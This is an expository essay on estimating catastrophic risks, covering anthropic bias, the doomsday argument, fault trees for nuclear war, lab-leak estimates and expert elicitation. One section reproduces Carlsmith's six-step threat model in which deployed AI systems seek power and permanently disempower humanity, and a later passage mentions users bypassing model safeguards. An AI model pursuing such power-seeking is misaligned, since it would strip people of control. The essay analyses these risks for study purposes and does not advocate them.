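The risk analyst Gordon Woo recommends adding near misses to the record, since a short record will often contain no examples of a rare event. Beard and colleagues illustrate this with a 0.4% chance each year that an asteroid of a certain size will strike Earth. There is a 67% chance that 100 years of data will contain no strikes, in which case an analyst who looked only at strikes would underestimate the danger. But she could also count the asteroids that passed close by. Ignoring the pull of gravity, a circle around Earth with ten times its radius has 100 times the area, so about 100 asteroids should pass through it for every one that hits. If she counted 40 such passes in the century, she would expect 0.4 strikes per century, which is the correct rate.

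For asteroids, analysts can use geometry to calculate how many near misses to expect for each strike. Researchers have also used near misses to estimate the risk of nuclear war, but they have no similar way to calculate how many to expect for each war. If ten false alarms and crises each had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, the expected number of wars would be 0.1. If each had a 20% chance, the expected number would be two, and we would have been lucky to avoid one. The incidents are real data, but the percentages are based on judgement, often with the help of a fault tree.

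### The anthropic shadow

If a volcanic eruption had wiped out humanity, no one would be alive to find its ash. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record therefore makes the risk of such catastrophes look lower than it is. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of possible history that no one could survive to observe.

In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability P over some stretch of the past, and our ancestors would have survived it with probability Q. Take P = 50% and Q = 10%, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. Catastrophe strikes 500 of them, and life survives on 50. The other 500 escape it altogether. So 550 planets have someone left to study the rocks, and on only 50 of those, about 9%, do the rocks contain a catastrophe. Anyone who used that 9% as the probability would be too low by a factor of 5.5. The general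 formula for this factor is

(1 − P + PQ) / Q,

which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

They think the bias affects estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and very strong solar flares when those estimates rely mostly on traces found on Earth. Evidence from elsewhere can help, such as direct searches for dangerous asteroids. The Moon preserves its craters better than Earth does, but scientists can't date enough of them precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusually violent period about 4 billion years ago.

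Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that survivors tend to find fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But he argues that survival is also evidence of a low rate, because life is unlikely to last long on a planet where deadly eruptions are common. The two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true rate if the record is long enough.

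Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an eruption in each million years is either 50% or 10%, both equally credible at first, and that life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Over ten million years, life has a 0.25% chance of surviving at the high rate and a 39% chance at the low rate, so survival favours the low rate by about 154 to 1. If the survivors then find traces of exactly one eruption, that finding is 3.9 times as likely among survivors at the high rate, which is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. Combining the two leaves odds of about 40 to 1 in favour of the low rate. These odds don't depend on the chance of surviving an eruption, and they are the same as for a coin that lands heads once in ten flips, when its chance of heads was thought equally likely to be 50% or 10%.

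People often compare the anthropic shadow to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, where the catch can't show whether the pond has smaller fish. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has such large holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish.

Estimates based on past survival depend on whether our existence counts as evidence about the rate of catastrophes. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that it doesn't. If intelligent life needs 4.6 billion years to evolve, they argued, all observers will find that their planet has lasted that long, even if most planets are sterilised every thousand years. To avoid this bias, they used the formation times of habitable planets to calculate a limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall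 (2019) had to consider the same bias when they used humanity's long survival to set an upper limit on the natural extinction rate.

For a single planet, Thomas seems to have the better argument. His opponents can reply that in a universe with enough planets, somebody would exist to ask the question whichever rate is correct. The dispute matters little for most hazards. The factor in the simple model is never more than 1/Q, so for an event that humanity would survive nine times in ten, it is at most about 1.1, which is much smaller than the disagreement over supervolcanoes.

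### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument uses the number of people born so far, roughly 100 billion, to argue that humanity is more likely to end early than we would otherwise think. Suppose humanity will end after either 200 billion births or 200 trillion. If you think of yourself as a random member of everyone who will ever live, you are certain to be among the first 200 billion if the total is 200 billion, but have a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is 200 trillion. Learning that you are among the first 200 billion should therefore multiply the odds of the earlier end by 1,000.

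The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's version uses time instead of births. It gives something that has lasted T years a 1/(1 + t/T) chance of lasting another t years, the same formula that Sevilla and Erdil recommend for an event that has never happened. For a species 200,000 years old, this implies a 2.5% chance of ending within 5,100 years, or about 0.05% within a century. Simpson (2016) used a different version in *Apocalypse Now?* to get his annual risk of more than 0.2%, which compounds over a century to more than 300 times Gott's figure.

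Beard and colleagues think such arguments could still help people choose a prior. The main objection is that you were more likely to exist if humanity has a longer future, because more people will then exist. If there are 1,000 times as many people, you were 1,000 times as likely to be one of them, which exactly cancels the shift towards an early end. But the same reasoning would make us nearly certain, without looking, that the universe contains a vast number of people, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Simpson argues that the objection fails once we allow for the different ways observers could be spread across the universe. Mogensen argues in *Doomsday rings twice* (2019) that the standard argument has a crucial flaw, but that a related one, about how unlikely we are to be among the most important people ever, does not share it. Depending on which of these arguments she accepts,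 a forecaster could change her odds by a factor of 1,000 or not at all before she considers any particular hazard.

### Allowing for mistakes

Any of these arguments could be wrong, and a small chance of error can matter more than a very low calculated risk. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave the general formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

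P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is flawed. If P(X|A) is one in a billion and the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the overall risk depends on P(X|not A).

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk | Compared with the calculated risk |
|---|---|---|
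| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | the same |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 2 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 100 times |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | about 10,000 times |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that uncertainty about a very low estimate should not reassure us. For example, if there is even a one in a thousand chance that the figure of one in 16 trillion for war is wrong and their own method is right, the annual risk rises to about 5 in a billion, more than 80,000 times the original figure.

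High estimates change much less when we allow for possible mistakes. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the 55% estimate for nuclear war is based on a mistake, and that the risk in that case is only 10%. The overall estimate is still about 50%.

P(A) and P(X|not A) are hard to find because an analyst can't derive either from the argument. She could check how often similar calculations have turned out to be wrong, but she would first have to decide which calculations are similar.

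## Does breaking a risk into steps give a better estimate?

Decomposition means splitting a catastrophe into steps, estimating the probability of each, and combining the results. Some steps may have a historical record even though the catastrophe has none. For example, there has been no nuclear war since 1945, but there have been crises and false alarms that could have led to one. Steps without a record may still be easier to judge one at a time.

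### Chains, fault trees and Bayesian networks

The simplest decomposition is a chain of conditional probabilities. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B),

where P(B|A) is the probability of B if A has happened. If there is a 2% chance of a crisis each year and one crisis in ten leads to war, the chance of war by this route is 0.2% a year.

A fault tree can combine several routes to disaster, whereas a chain describes only one. It starts from the disaster and works backwards through its possible causes, which meet at "and" and "or" gates. An "and" gate requires all its inputs to happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An "or" gate requires at least one. If it has two independent inputs with probabilities a and b, the result is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale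 use of fault trees to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study also used event trees, which start from an initial fault and branch forwards to its possible outcomes.

Simple fault trees treat the inputs to a gate as independent, which can make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose, using invented figures, that two safeguards against a mistaken missile launch each fail 10% of the time. If they are independent, they fail together 1% of the time. Now suppose each fails 5% of the time in calm periods and 55% of the time during crises, which take up a tenth of the time. Each still fails 10% of the time overall, but they fail together 3.25% of the time.

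A Bayesian network can represent this with one node for the crisis, one for each safeguard, and arrows from the crisis to the safeguards. A table gives the chance that each safeguard fails with and without a crisis. Someone who learned that both safeguards had failed could also use the network to calculate the chance that a crisis was under way, which would be 93%.

The nodes can also have more than two states. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, notes that a cooling pump in a power plant usually either works or doesn't, while crises vary continuously in severity.

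Any fault tree can be turned into a Bayesian network, according to research that Beard and colleagues cite, but the extra detail can require many probabilities. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, can need 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent two countries that keep raising their alert levels in response to each other.

### Three models of nuclear war

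In 2008 Hellman published a model of how a crisis over Cuba could lead to a full-scale nuclear war. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012) goes through the model's four steps for his students.

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a Cuban crisis | 6% a year | Three events in 50 years |
| It becomes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | One of the three did |
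| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Statements by people involved in 1962 |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | Judgement |
| **All four** | **0.02–0.5% a year** | |

Over a century, the result compounds to between 2% and 39%. Hellman compared it to the risk of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants.

Hellman's first two steps contain less information than they seem to. He counted three events in 50 years, one of which became a crisis, so multiplying the two estimates gives one crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year. If he had counted ten events and still one crisis, the first estimate would have risen to 20% a year and the second would have fallen to one in ten, but their product would still be 2%. Splitting the risk into steps may help a government see where to intervene, but the estimate still rests on one crisis. Hellman thought 1% or 4% a year would also be defensible.

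For the third step, Hellman had two estimates of the odds of war. Kennedy put them between one in three and even, and his adviser McGeorge Bundy put them at about 1%. Hellman discounted Bundy's estimate because the Americans didn't know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and had hardly considered that the island might have battlefield nuclear weapons. Using 1% would have cut the bottom of his final range from 0.02% to 0.002% a year. He also suspected that Kennedy had meant full-scale war, which would make the fourth step unnecessary, but he kept it "to avoid being seen as alarmist". Beard and colleagues call this cherry-picking. Discounting Bundy's estimate raised the result and keeping the fourth step lowered it, so it is hard to say which way his choices biased it overall.

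Hellman calls the range a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that doesn't involve Cuba, but this is true only if his four inputs are not too high. His later, broader assessment, *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), was much more pessimistic. He compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, that would be about 1% and 17% a year.

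*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree to study a war in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. In the American system, a first warning leads operators to hold a Missile Display Conference. If a second kind of sensor confirms the warning, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are still confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference, where the president decides whether to launch. The model assumes that Russia's system works similarly.

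The tree has branches for crises and calm periods. In both, the false alarm can come from an ordinary cause, such as a faulty chip, or from a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like an attack by the other country. During a crisis, a warning from a single kind of sensor may also be enough if nobody can explain it in time.

For ordinary false alarms, Barrett and colleagues used American records from 1977 to 1983, which show between 43 and 255 first-level alarms and either zero or two second-level alarms a year. They put the annual probability of a crisis between 0 and 6%, most likely 2%, and assumed a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. They based the probability of nuclear terrorism on a survey of security experts.

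The weakest input is the probability that leaders would launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had made a leader explicitly consider launching, which occurred when Russia detected a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. For events that had never happened, they used the same reasoning as Laplace's rule, which would give an average launch probability of one in three after one such alarm and no launch. They acknowledge that the method is better at giving a range than a best estimate.

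| Can a false alarm in calm times cause a launch? | Mean annual risk | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02–7% |
| No | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001–5% |

The higher mean is above the 1.2% that Laplace's rule gives for nuclear war of any kind, but that doesn't refute it. Barrett and colleagues checked their results against 37 years without an inadvertent war, which can rule out only annual risks above about 8%. They also noted that their 0.9% median was close to Hellman's estimate of about 1%. This is weak confirmation, because Hellman's estimate covered all causes of war and they took their probability of a crisis from his work.

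Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to include every important route to nuclear war, and found 14. In six of them, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack but strikes first anyway, during a crisis or a conventional war. In the other eight, it wrongly believes that an attack has begun. The model adds the rates for the two groups:

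λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F.

Here λ is the expected number of nuclear wars per year, λ_T is the rate of threats that could provoke a deliberate first strike, and λ_F is the rate of false beliefs that an attack is under way. P_T is the probability that such a threat leads to war, and P_F is the probability that such a false belief does.

Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the nuclear attacks of 1945. But they gave no probability of war, because that would require knowing how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree. By one account, an officer named Vasili Arkhipov stopped his submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban crisis, but by another, the crew never came close to firing it. Some experts think many of the incidents nearly led to war, while at least one thinks none since 1945 did. Adding routes to a model makes it more complete,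 but each one adds probabilities that nobody knows.

### The same model, millions of times apart

Both sides in the dispute over gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more transmissible or more dangerous, broke the risk into only two steps: a laboratory worker becomes infected, and the infection then escapes control and causes a pandemic.

Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014) took a published rate of about 0.2% a year for infections in high-containment laboratories and multiplied it by a 5–60% chance that an infection with a new, transmissible influenza virus would spread widely. The result was a risk of roughly 0.01–0.1% a year for each laboratory doing such work. The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose group worked on H5N1 bird flu, started from the same data and concluded that his research would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. His estimate of the risk is 3 million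 to 33 million times lower than theirs. Beard and colleagues describe the gap as more than seven orders of magnitude, which holds for the upper part of that range.

The ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Daniel Rozell's summary, which attributes Fouchier's result to the special safety precautions in his laboratory. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how far those precautions reduce accidents below the published rate. If Lipsitch and Inglesby's infection rate is used, Fouchier's result would require that only about one infection in 66 million cause a pandemic.

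Extra precautions surely help, and Fouchier could fairly object to a rate based on other laboratories. But discounts this large are plausible only if the precautions almost never fail together. Seven independent precautions that each cut the risk tenfold would cut it by a factor of ten million, though a careless worker or a badly run laboratory can make several fail at once. Even a 1% chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure applied to Fouchier's laboratory would raise his estimate to one in a million a year.

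In 2014 the White House imposed a moratorium on some of this research. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) describe in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* how the National Institutes of Health then hired their firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the research's risks and benefits. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that the firm put the annual probability of an accidental pandemic from such research in the United States at 0.002–0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four to cover the rest of the world, which gave 0.016–0.8%. The firm's US range covers many laboratories, so it isn't directly comparable with either side's figure. The upper end of that range is 50 times the lower end, even though the assessment was very detailed.

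### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used a longer chain of steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The table shows his estimates in shortened form, and the results of moving every estimate up or down by ten percentage points.

| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Ten points lower | Carlsmith | Ten points higher |
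|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan and act with advanced skills | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that will | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
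| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **1.6%** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** |

Small changes to the individual probabilities have a large effect on the result. Few people could justify choosing 40% over 50% for a judgement of this kind, but raising all six probabilities by ten percentage points multiplies the final estimate by about 2.5, and lowering them by ten points divides it by about three. In May 2022 Carlsmith revised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Readers who disagree with him can at least see which step to dispute, which is much harder with an estimate given as a single number.

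### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of extinction, argues that chains like this can make almost anything look unlikely, a mistake he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance was about 2%, but he won the nomination.

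One win doesn't refute a 2% forecast, since unlikely things happen. But the calculation had a flaw that people could have seen beforehand. A candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances at the fourth should be higher than they seemed at the start. People who estimate each stage separately tend to forget this.

People also tend to avoid probabilities close to 100%. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% will get at most about 11% for a chain of ten steps, even if each step is 99% likely and the correct answer is about 90%.

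A chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. Hellman considered only Cuba, and Carlsmith's total doesn't include people using AI to seize power for themselves. Both omissions make the total too low, as hedging in a chain does. Listing more routes fixes the omission but can make the total too high. If a cautious forecaster gives each of 14 independent routes at least a 1% chance because zero sounds overconfident, her total will be at least 13%. People tend to give an event a higher probability after dividing it into parts, which psychologists call the unpacking effect.

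Defenders of decomposition reply that the multiplication is valid. An event's probability equals the product of the probabilities of its steps, if each is conditional on the earlier steps and the steps cover every route to the event. They say the objection applies to how people choose the numbers, and forecasters can check those for consistency. For example, Carlsmith's estimates for his last three steps multiply to about 25%. Someone who accepts each estimate but puts the chance of all three steps happening at 50% has contradicted herself, and should work out which answer she believes.

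She could also write a chain for the opposite outcome. If survival requires six things to go right and she gives each a 65% chance, humanity's chance of surviving comes out at 7.5%. The same hedging that made catastrophe look unlikely in the other chain now makes it look very likely. If her two chains imply very different risks, her estimate depends heavily on how she framed the question.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

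Every step in these chains is uncertain, so multiplying single best guesses hides most of what the forecaster doesn't know. Beard and colleagues point out that multiplying the ends of the ranges, as Hellman did, overstates the uncertainty, because several inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes at the same time.

An analyst can instead give each input a probability distribution, which describes how likely its possible values are. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Barrett and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions. If every value between 10% and 50% is equally likely for each of Hellman's last two steps, and the two are independent, 90% of the results fall between about 0.05% and 0.38% a year. His published range was wider, at 0.02–0.5%.

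But the two steps probably aren't independent. If leaders are more reckless than we think, both probabilities are too low. If the two always rise and fall together, the 90% range widens to about 0.03–0.46%, and the average rises from 0.18% to 0.21%. Barrett and colleagues mostly assumed that their inputs were uncorrelated, so their very wide intervals may still be too narrow.

Distributions also show the difference between a typical result and an average one. In the first row of the table, the mean is more than twice the median because a minority of simulations give high risks. The mean is the overall probability of war, so it is better for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

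When several people estimate each step, multiplying the medians can also give a different result from the median of their own totals. Suppose three experts put the chance that a technology is developed at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then prove fatal at 90%, 50% and 10%, in the same order. Multiplying the two medians gives 25%, but the experts' own totals are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

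### Present practice

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts to find out how well such models work for AI risks, mainly cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control. Murray and colleagues (2025) split an attack into steps, ask experts about each one, and run a Monte Carlo simulation. Another approach uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether the risk has crossed a threshold that should trigger action, such as a pause in deployment. There is no consensus on which kind of model suits which risk.

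Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection, so one improvement could raise the probability of several steps at once. Modelling this dependence is laborious, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten inputs have 45. Many models also cover only some of the ways an attack could happen, so workshop participants thought their estimates might be lower bounds, which can show that a danger deserves attention but not that a system is safe.

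Breaking a risk into more steps may not improve the estimate. When data are sparse, a large model can give a false sense of accuracy because its result depends on many poorly supported numbers. Researchers also can't yet test these models against the catastrophes they describe, whereas insurers can test flood models against floods. Researchers can check whether the result changes much when they vary an input, but a model whose result barely changes can still be wrong.

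Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest building several models and comparing them. Even if the models give different estimates of a risk, the same measures may reduce it most in all of them. For example, the median risks under Barrett and colleagues' two sets of assumptions differ by a factor of three. But under both, moving each country's missile submarines far from the other's coast reduces the risk more than having both countries lower their alert levels half the time.

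## How are experts questioned about specific hazards?

Some steps in a risk model lack data, so an analyst has to rely on judgement. Structured expert elicitation is a formal way of collecting it. The analyst chooses experts by stated criteria, asks them all the same precise question, has them say how unsure they are, and combines their answers by a fixed rule. Usually she also shows them one another's reasons and lets them revise their answers.

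### The procedure

The analyst first decides who counts as an expert. Specialists know the most about a hazard, but some chose the field because the danger already worried them, so a careful analyst also looks for people who disagree.

She then words the question so that every expert interprets it the same way. "Will the Greenland ice sheet melt?" leaves open how much of it would melt, by when and after how much warming. An expert who expects it to melt over the next thousand years could honestly answer yes or no.

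If the answer is a quantity, such as a rise in sea level, experts usually give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These are the values that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. A well-calibrated expert's range from the 5th to the 95th percentile will contain the true value nine times in ten, but most people make this range too narrow. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that a few hours of training can fix the problem, but few of the people who publish estimates of existential risk mention having had any.

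In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and give their reasons. A facilitator sends round an anonymous summary, asks anyone with an extreme answer to justify it, and has everyone answer again, ideally until they converge. A three-round study usually takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz's *Scalable Delphi* (2026). Beard and colleagues warn that some experts will move their answers towards the group's just to avoid spoiling the agreement.

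The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) does not aim for consensus. Experts argue with one another directly, then each submits a final estimate anonymously. An expert can find out exactly why a colleague disagrees, which is hard to do from a summary. But discussion can also make experts disagree more, especially if they identify with rival disciplines or political camps.

### Weighting experts by their test results

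In both methods, the analyst can take the mean or median of the final answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model" instead gives some experts more weight than others. Each expert's weight depends on how well they answer extra questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't.

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bands. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. To find it, the analyst calculates

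2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers in band i and pᵢ is the share that should be there. She then looks up the result in a table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Calibration alone would reward an expert who gives very wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score, which is higher for narrower ones. For one question it is

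Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the fraction of the whole plausible range that band i covers. The analyst averages this over the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score.

Suppose three experts answer 20 questions whose answers could be anywhere from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same range for every question, centred on 50, and the true answers fall evenly on either side of 50.

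| Expert | 90% range | Answers outside it | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25–75 | 2 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 74% |
| B | 40–60 | 6 of 20 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 24% |
| C | 45–55 | 8 of 20 | 0.006 | 1.76 | 0.01 | 2% |

Expert C sounds the most precise but gets almost no weight. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds and information scores rarely do, so calibration usually determines the result. Many analysts also exclude anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff.

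Beard and colleagues report that Cooke's method has outperformed simple averaging in several studies. But they think it is poorly suited to existential risk, because nobody can test experts on catastrophes that have never happened. An analyst could test them on more ordinary events, such as the next few years of progress in artificial intelligence, but there is no obvious way to tell how well the results would predict their performance on long-range questions. Like the Brier score, the test is too coarse to show whether an expert can distinguish between very small risks.

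### Climate tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small extra change, for example in temperature, produces a disproportionately large response. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked scientists about five possible ones:

- a near-shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north
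- the melting of the Greenland ice sheet until the island is largely ice-free
- the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet
- the loss of at least half the Amazon rainforest
- a lasting shift towards El Niño conditions in the Pacific

Fifty-two experts took part between October 2005 and April 2006, and 43 of them gave probabilities. Each chose which tipping points to comment on, so 10 to 16 people gave probabilities for each one. They considered three paths of warming up to 2200: less than 2°C above the temperature in 2000, 2–4°C, and more than 4°C. They judged whether a change would be triggered, meaning that it would start or become inevitable, not whether it would finish, since an ice sheet can take many centuries to melt.

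Kriegler and colleagues let each expert give a lower and an upper probability, which they interpreted as betting prices. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if the Amazon tips. An expert with a precise credence of 30% would buy it for less than 30 cents and sell it for more. An expert who is less sure might pay no more than 10 cents and refuse to sell for less than 60, which gives an interval of 0.1 to 0.6. An interval from 0 to 1 means that the expert has no idea.

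Experts narrowed their answers in stages, which was meant to discourage overconfidence. They first said whether triggering or not triggering was more likely, then ruled out verbal descriptions that didn't fit their view, and then gave numbers. They could revise their answers afterwards. A third of the resulting intervals covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1.

The intervals were still informative. For warming of more than 4°C, most experts put the lower bound on the probability of each of the five changes at 0.1 or higher, and for Greenland and the Amazon most put it at 0.5 or higher. Many also thought the changes could affect one another, usually for the worse.

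Kriegler and colleagues then calculated a lower bound for the probability of triggering at least one of the five tipping points. For each one, they used only answers from the people who rated themselves most expert on it. They had no good way to score those people, so they tried both equal weights and weights that could vary from zero to twice an equal share, choosing whichever combination gave the lowest result.

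| Warming by 2200, relative to 2000 | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, varying weights |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2°C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2–4°C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| More than 4°C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The study's headline figures, 0.16 and 0.56, are lower bounds. The upper bounds were practically 1 in nearly every case, so the full estimate for medium warming is between 16% and 100%. Even this wide range is enough to reject the view that such changes are remote possibilities, which is what Kriegler and colleagues wanted to test.

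They acknowledged that volunteers might be unusually worried about tipping points, but argued that the experts disagreed too much to be a like-minded group. I don't find this fully reassuring, because people who disagree widely can still be unusually worried on average.

The study estimates P₁, the probability of the initial event in Baum's formula, but not what would follow for humanity, so even a bound of 0.56 implies little about existential catastrophe. One participant declined to give a probability for Greenland because they thought the fastest possible melt, over 600 years, was too slow to be dangerous.

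### Ice sheets

Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall tried another way of judging experts when they studied how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. They asked for the same estimate twice, two years apart, and didn't let anyone look up their first answer. An expert whose answer changes a lot may have been guessing. But Beard and colleagues point out that she may also have learned something in the meantime, and rewarding consistency would then penalise her for learning. Bamber and Aspinall found the experts "exceedingly uncertain" about the main question.

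In 2019 Bamber, Aspinall, Cooke and others used Cooke's protocol to question 22 specialists about the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. The specialists gave percentiles for each ice sheet's gains and losses of ice for four dates between 2050 and 2300, under a cooler and a hotter scenario. Lorenz and Fritz reanalysed the individual answers with equal weights and found a median contribution to sea level of about 120 millimetres by 2050 in the hotter scenario. The published median, which used performance weights, was close to that, so the weighting made little difference, at least for this figure.

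### Pandemics

In interviews, David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they doubted that this could ever happen. Beard and colleagues, who describe these unpublished interviews, add that the specialists had little experience of thinking in probabilities.

Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic and asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not be. He then had the specialists imagine what such a disease would have to be like. After that, they gave useful answers and agreed reasonably well with one another. Only one still called the event impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it in time. None would let Manheim quote them, because they feared for their reputations. His questions drew out knowledge that a written survey would have missed, but an interviewer who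 argues people into accepting a scenario may also raise the probability they give it.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records how large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system matched a top team of virologists on a test of virology expertise.

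Most participants didn't expect that to happen until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports in its summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. The experts expected safeguards to reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI had given half of non-experts a dangerous capability, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

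The institute later tested its forecasters on a related question with a known answer. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a randomised trial of whether LLMs from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work. The 77 forecasters included 30 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.

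| | Succeeded without an LLM | Succeeded with an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but did worst, although the groups were small and this was only one trial. The 15 most accurate forecasters gave a lower risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, with a median of 0.18% compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. Using only the most accurate forecasters resembles Cooke's method, and here it changed the median by less than a factor of two. Individual forecasts differed far more, with a quarter at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

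The initial 0.3% is puzzling because it matches the baseline in the earlier study, although by then an AI system had apparently passed the test that was supposed to raise the risk fivefold. The experts did not necessarily contradict themselves, since the two panels contained different people and the second question also counted outbreaks that cost a trillion dollars. But the matching figures are a reason to be wary of what experts say they would believe if something happened.

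### Nuclear war

The same institute and the Open Nuclear Network ran the largest elicitation on nuclear risk. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that by 2045 one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years. They ran one survey from March to May 2024 and a second, on policies, from June to August.

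They required experts to have at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. To avoid a like-minded panel, they asked people to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them and two who would largely disagree. 110 experts and 41 superforecasters completed the first survey, and the typical participant spent nine hours on the two surveys. Members of the public answered a shorter version.

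| Group | Number | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% |
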